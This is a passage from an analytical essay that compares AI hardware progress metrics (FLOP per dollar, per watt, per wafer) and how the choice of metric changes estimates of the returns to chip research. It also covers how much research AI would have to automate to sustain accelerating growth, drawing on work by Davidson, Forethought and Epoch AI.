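One generation is a poor guide to the trend in FLOP/s per wafer. In the generation before that, from the A100 to the H100, it rose 3.2-fold, with nearly the same die size. Over both generations, FLOP/s per wafer rose about 3.6-fold in four years, a continuous rate of 32 percent a year. Transistors per die rose from 54 billion to 104 billion, so density accounts for about half of that growth. The other half came from more arithmetic per transistor.

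A factory might run short of packaging or memory as well as wafers. Each chip needs packaging and stacks of memory, and memory makes up about half of the B200's production cost. If memory were the scarce part, denser logic would not help.

### If a chip used half as much electricity

Running an H100 at its full 700 watts for a year takes about 6,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs $490 at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip costs $28,000 and lasts four years, that adds $7,000 a year, so electricity is about 6.5 percent of the total.

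Halving the chip's energy use would save $245 a year, and a dollar would buy about 3 percent more computation. FLOP per dollar of chip price, the usual measure, would not change. But a site with 70 megawatts could run 200,000 of these chips instead of 100,000, doubling its compute, if its owner could find another $2.8 billion to buy the extra chips.

Halving the chip's price instead lets a dollar buy 88 percent more computation over the chip's life, but adds no computation at the 70-megawatt site.

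The electricity share is higher if one counts all the power the data centre uses. If GPUs use about 40 percent of that power, each H100 accounts for 1,750 watts, which costs about $1,200 a year. That is 15 percent of the combined cost of chip and electricity, and halving the electricity cost would let a dollar buy 8 percent more computation. The true share is lower, because buildings, networks and other equipment also cost money.

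Electricity will probably not become the main cost soon. If FLOP per dollar keeps growing by 49 percent a year and FLOP per watt by 40 percent, the cost of electricity relative to the chip rises by about 6 percent a year. At that rate, starting from $490 for electricity and $7,000 for the chip, the two costs would take more than 40 years to become equal.

Successful research on energy efficiency could even lower FLOP per dollar. A developer that cannot get more power might pay twice as much for a chip that delivers the same performance with half the power. If NVIDIA charged that price, FLOP per dollar would halve, but the developer could run twice as many chips on the same power supply, doubling its compute for four times the spending.

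### Which limit applied in 2026?

Quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. These figures are in 2025 dollars and are sums of Epoch AI's estimates for each kind of chip. Performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold over the same period, so the compute that buyers added each quarter rose about 40-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth came from higher spending and the rest from better performance per dollar.

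Reports from 2026 suggest that the biggest buyers are now limited more by factory output than by money. Apple and NVIDIA have reserved nearly all of TSMC's most advanced capacity, and according to Shilov, TSMC plans to charge a premium for extra capacity in 2027. Customers who could not afford the chips they had already ordered would be unlikely to pay that premium. NVIDIA's high margin is also consistent with a shortage, although a company with few strong competitors could earn such a margin without one.

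This evidence is much weaker on electricity. Epoch AI counts chips in its series when companies sell them, and warns that newly sold chips may not be running yet. If thousands of chips were in warehouses waiting for a grid connection, sales and prices might look the same for some time. Developers can also face different limits, so a start-up may lack money while a large cloud company has money but lacks power at a particular site.

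The limits also change over time. In *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how fast AI might advance, Tom Davidson expected that once companies and governments grasped AI's economic potential, they would be willing to pay for more chips than the industry could design and make. He guessed that the number of chips could then grow by about 22 percent a year. His evidence included TSMC's revenue, which had grown by 14 to 29 percent a year, and wartime munitions output, which had mostly grown by 20 to 45 percent. A new chip factory takes two to five years to build.

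When factory output limits the supply of compute, better chip designs can add compute sooner than denser manufacturing processes. NVIDIA can improve a design and have TSMC make it on existing production lines. A denser process may need new machines or a new factory, so if AI invented one, the extra compute could take years to arrive.

### Why lower margins are not a return to research

If NVIDIA's margin fell from 80 percent to zero, the price of its chips would fall to a fifth of its current level and FLOP per dollar would rise fivefold. That is a little over two doublings, or about four years of growth at the recent rate. After that, no amount of research could produce further gains from cutting the margin.

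Counting a fall in margins as progress therefore makes r overstate what more research will achieve. Suppose NVIDIA's margin fell from 80 to 60 percent over ten years, which would halve its prices. FLOP per dollar would grow about 7 percentage points a year faster. With research effort growing by 6.8 percent a year, that would raise the estimate of r by about 1.

Lower margins could still help AI speed up chip research, because a developer with a fixed budget could buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them. The next improvement in chips would come sooner, but each later doubling of research would yield no more than before. If factory output is the limit, lower margins do not provide this one-off gain, because the factories still make the same number of chips. Buyers keep more of the money, and NVIDIA has less to spend on research.

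### FLOP per dollar, treated as FLOP per chip

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measured hardware quality by FLOP per dollar. He fitted a growth model to historical data and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research produced about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. This is consistent with the recent growth rates he gives, about 25 percent a year for FLOP per dollar and about 5 percent for cumulative spending.

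Bloom and colleagues' transistor counts also give an r of about 5, but for different reasons:

Transistor count: 35 ÷ 6.8 ≈ 5

FLOP per dollar: 25 ÷ 5 = 5

Davidson estimates slower progress than Bloom and colleagues (25 percent against 35 percent) and slower growth in research (5 percent against 6.8 percent). The two differences happen to cancel, so both estimates of r are about 5. Dividing his 25 percent by their 6.8 percent would give 3.7, and dividing their 35 percent by his 5 percent would give 7, so the agreement is weak evidence that r is 5. Davidson also adjusts research spending for inflation, while Bloom and colleagues adjust it for wages. If wages rose faster than prices, his method gives higher growth in research effort, and so a lower r, than theirs would.

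Davidson expected production to be the limit, so in his forecasts he treated FLOP per dollar as something like FLOP per chip, and spending on chips as the number of chips. That let him ignore the effect of a surge in demand on chip prices. But the r of 5 came from data on FLOP per dollar, and the two measures have grown at different rates. Epoch AI compared NVIDIA's GB300 with its 2016 P100 and found a 200-fold gain per chip but only a 37-fold gain per dollar. For the same amount of research, r would be about 50% higher if measured per chip rather than per dollar.

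When factory output is the constraint, FLOP/s per wafer is a better metric than FLOP/s per chip. The GB300, like the B200, contains two large dies, and a per-chip metric counts the extra silicon as research progress.

Davidson's model also shows how slowly a research boom can take effect. If annual spending had been growing by 5 percent a year and then began to grow by 17 percent, the growth rate of cumulative spending would take about eight years to pass 10 percent. With an r of 5, FLOP per dollar would eventually grow by 85 percent a year, but its growth rate would rise only gradually in the first few years.

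### How much research would AI have to automate?

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. They call growth explosive if the growth rate itself keeps rising. They measure hardware quality as compute per unit of investment, which is close to FLOP per dollar. Their r of 5 comes from Bloom and colleagues' transistor counts, but their hardware growth rate of 37 percent a year comes from Epoch AI and is for a different metric.

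Their 37 percent growth rate and r of 5 imply that research effort grows by 7.4 percent a year, compared with 6.8 percent in Bloom and colleagues' data. Using 6.8 percent instead gives an r of 5.4. If the 37 percent is compounded annually, like the identical figure in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the continuous rate is 31 percent. An r of 5 then implies that research effort grows by 6.3 percent a year, while using 6.8 percent gives an r of 4.6.

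The mismatch hardly matters with these numbers, but only because transistor counts and compute per dollar have grown at similar rates. Pairing an r of 5 with the recent growth in TSMC's transistor density, 14 percent a year, would have implied that research effort had to grow by only 2.8 percent a year.

To find out how much research AI would have to automate, suppose better chips double the available compute, which then runs twice as many AI researchers. If AI does a fifth of the work in chip research, total research input rises by a fifth of a doubling, or about 15 percent. With an r of 5, that produces one more doubling of hardware quality, so the process just sustains itself. For each round to come faster than the last, hardware research alone has to satisfy

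share of research automated × r > 1

If AI automates the same share of software research, the two values of r add together, because better software also lets the same chips do more. The last column of the table assumes an r of 1 for software.

| r for hardware | Share needed, hardware research alone | Share needed, hardware and software research |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
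| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.5 | Impossible | 67% |

If r is below 1, automating hardware research cannot cause acceleration by itself, because the required share would exceed 100 percent. Including software research makes the answer less sensitive to the hardware metric. Lowering r for hardware from 5 to 0.5 then raises the required share from 17 to 67 percent, which is still below 100 percent.

The hardware metric still matters when software research falls just short of the threshold. Davidson and colleagues simulate full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors. Growth in their model then becomes infinite within six years, which no real economy could do but which indicates very fast acceleration. A rough version of the same case, counting only software and hardware, adds the two contributions:

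(100% × software r) + (5% × hardware r)

If software r is 1, the total exceeds 1 for any positive hardware r. But if software r is 0.8, the total is 1.05 when hardware r is 5 and 0.95 when hardware r is 3. Forethought cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for software r, so 0.8 is quite possible.

### The assumption of no bottlenecks

These thresholds assume no bottlenecks, meaning that more AI work on the automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of people and equipment on the rest. That is hard to believe when AI does only a fifth of the research. Doubling the number of AI designers may not speed up progress much if the same number of engineers have to test the designs in a factory.

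Davidson allowed for bottlenecks in his 2023 model. His best guess was that automating 20 percent of tasks would at most roughly double output, even with unlimited AI, because people would still have to do the other 80 percent. He applies the same logic to research. With an r of 5, doubling chip research would eventually make chips 32 times as good as they would otherwise be. But this gain would come only once, and progress would not keep accelerating unless AI took over more of the tasks.

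Physical equipment is another bottleneck. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI doing all the cognitive work could speed up hardware research at most about 100-fold without extra equipment. According to the 2026 paper's abstract, bottlenecks do not overturn its result if automation advances fast enough. The 20 percent threshold is therefore better read as the point where automation starts to matter a great deal than as a level where automation could stop and still lead to an explosion.

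### The threshold under each limit

The right value of r depends on the kind of shortage. The next table shows the share of hardware research that AI would have to automate, calculated by dividing the growth of research effort by the growth of the relevant metric. One column uses the historical growth in effort of 6.8 percent a year. The other assumes 20 percent, in case the research behind AI chips has grown much faster than semiconductor research did before 2014.

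| What is scarce | Metric | Growth per year | Share needed if effort grew 6.8% | Share needed if effort grew 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | FLOP per dollar, AI chips sold | 40% | 17% | 50% |
| Electricity | FLOP per watt, leading AI chips | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| Factory output | FLOP/s per wafer, A100 to B200 | 32% | 21% | 62% |

The three metrics use different number formats and cover different years, so small differences between the rows mean little. At either growth rate for research effort, the choice of metric changes the required share by at most 12 percentage points, while switching between the growth rates changes it by more than 30. For recent AI chips, the required share therefore depends more on how fast the research behind them has grown than on which of the three limits applies.

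Metrics that measure only one part of a chip's progress can give very different answers. TSMC's recent density growth gives an r of 2.1 at the historical growth in effort, so AI would have to automate 48 percent of the research. That figure applies if factory output is the limit and designers stop getting more arithmetic out of each transistor. Memory bandwidth per dollar gives an r of 1.1, so AI would have to automate 91 percent. This metric is the better guide if money is scarce and AI researchers spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, because hardware feedback depends on how much research the chips can run, not on their peak speed.

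### From 5 to 4 in Forethought's estimate

Forethought estimated in 2025 whether AI research on chips could sustain accelerating progress without help from other kinds of research. It took its starting value from Davidson's compute-centric study, so its metric is FLOP per dollar, and then made several rough adjustments:

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| All research inputs, including equipment | about 5 |
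| Cognitive work only, taken as 60% of inputs | about 3 |
| Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI | about 6 |
| Returns fall as researchers use up the easier improvements | about 4 |

Forethought then lowered the estimate again, by an unstated amount, because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. It still expected r to be comfortably above 1. It put the chance that chip research alone could sustain acceleration at roughly 65 percent, rising to about 75 percent with software research included and about 90 percent with AI and robots also building the factories. These estimates exclude the effects of regulation and other human obstacles.

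The first adjustment limits how much research AI could automate. If 40 percent of the input is equipment and experiments, AI can take over at most 60 percent, even if it does all the thinking. That is enough for an r of 5, which requires 20 percent. But if research effort behind AI chips has grown by 20 percent a year, the required shares in the previous table are 50, 59 and 62 percent. Automating all the thinking would then be enough for the first, barely enough for the second and not quite enough for the third.

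The increase from 3 to 6 therefore matters. Forethought justifies it by arguing that doubling the quality of hardware both doubles the number of AI researchers and lets developers use the extra compute to train better ones. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is a guess. A more capable AI might be far better at designing circuits but still have to wait just as long for a factory to produce test wafers.

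Together, the steps in the table multiply the starting value of r by 0.8, so a metric has to start above 1.25 to end above 1. TSMC's recent density starts at 2.1 and ends at 1.7, while memory bandwidth per dollar starts at 1.1 and ends at 0.9. Without the adjustment for more capable AI, the steps would multiply the starting value by 0.4, and even the density figure would end below 1. Forethought's conclusion therefore holds for the broad measures of computing power, using the historical growth in research effort, but for slower-growing metrics it depends on a guess about how useful more capable AI would be.

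### Why estimates of physical limits use FLOP per joule

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, switch to FLOP per joule. They do so because they also estimate how much energy AI chips could eventually use, and the two quantities multiply:

total FLOP/s = FLOP per joule × joules per second

They estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy available about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases could give AI chips about 300,000 times as much energy.

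They use Epoch AI's estimate that the energy efficiency of conventional chips could improve about 200-fold. They then estimate how much further other technologies could go before reaching Landauer's limit, the thermodynamic minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At that limit, one joule could erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. They assume that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so efficiency could improve about three-million-fold. Reversible circuits might go beyond that.

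Their figure for today's chips is somewhat high, since without sparsity the B200 performs only about half as many 8-bit operations per joule. Correcting it would double the estimated room for improvement, a small change when the estimate is already three-million-fold.

FLOP per joule suits this calculation because energy would ultimately limit a very large supply of compute, whatever chips cost. It would be the wrong metric for r while money or factory output is the limit. If researchers halved the cost of making a given chip, FLOP per joule would not change, but a developer short of money could buy up to twice as many chips. Doubling a factory's yield would also help a developer short of wafers, without reducing the energy each chip uses.

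The two metrics become more closely linked as chips get cheaper, because electricity makes up more of the cost of computation. In the H100 example, even a free chip would let a dollar buy only about 15 times as much computation as it does now. After that, FLOP per dollar could grow only if chips became more energy-efficient or electricity became cheaper.

Combining an r from one metric with a limit from another can also give misleading forecasts. Reaching the limit of conventional chips would take a 200-fold improvement in FLOP per joule, or 7.6 doublings. If r for FLOP per joule stayed at 5, cumulative research would need to grow less than three-fold to get there, compared with about 14-fold at an r of 2. It would be a mistake to assume that an r of 5 from transistor counts, which have a different limit, holds for the last few doublings of energy efficiency.
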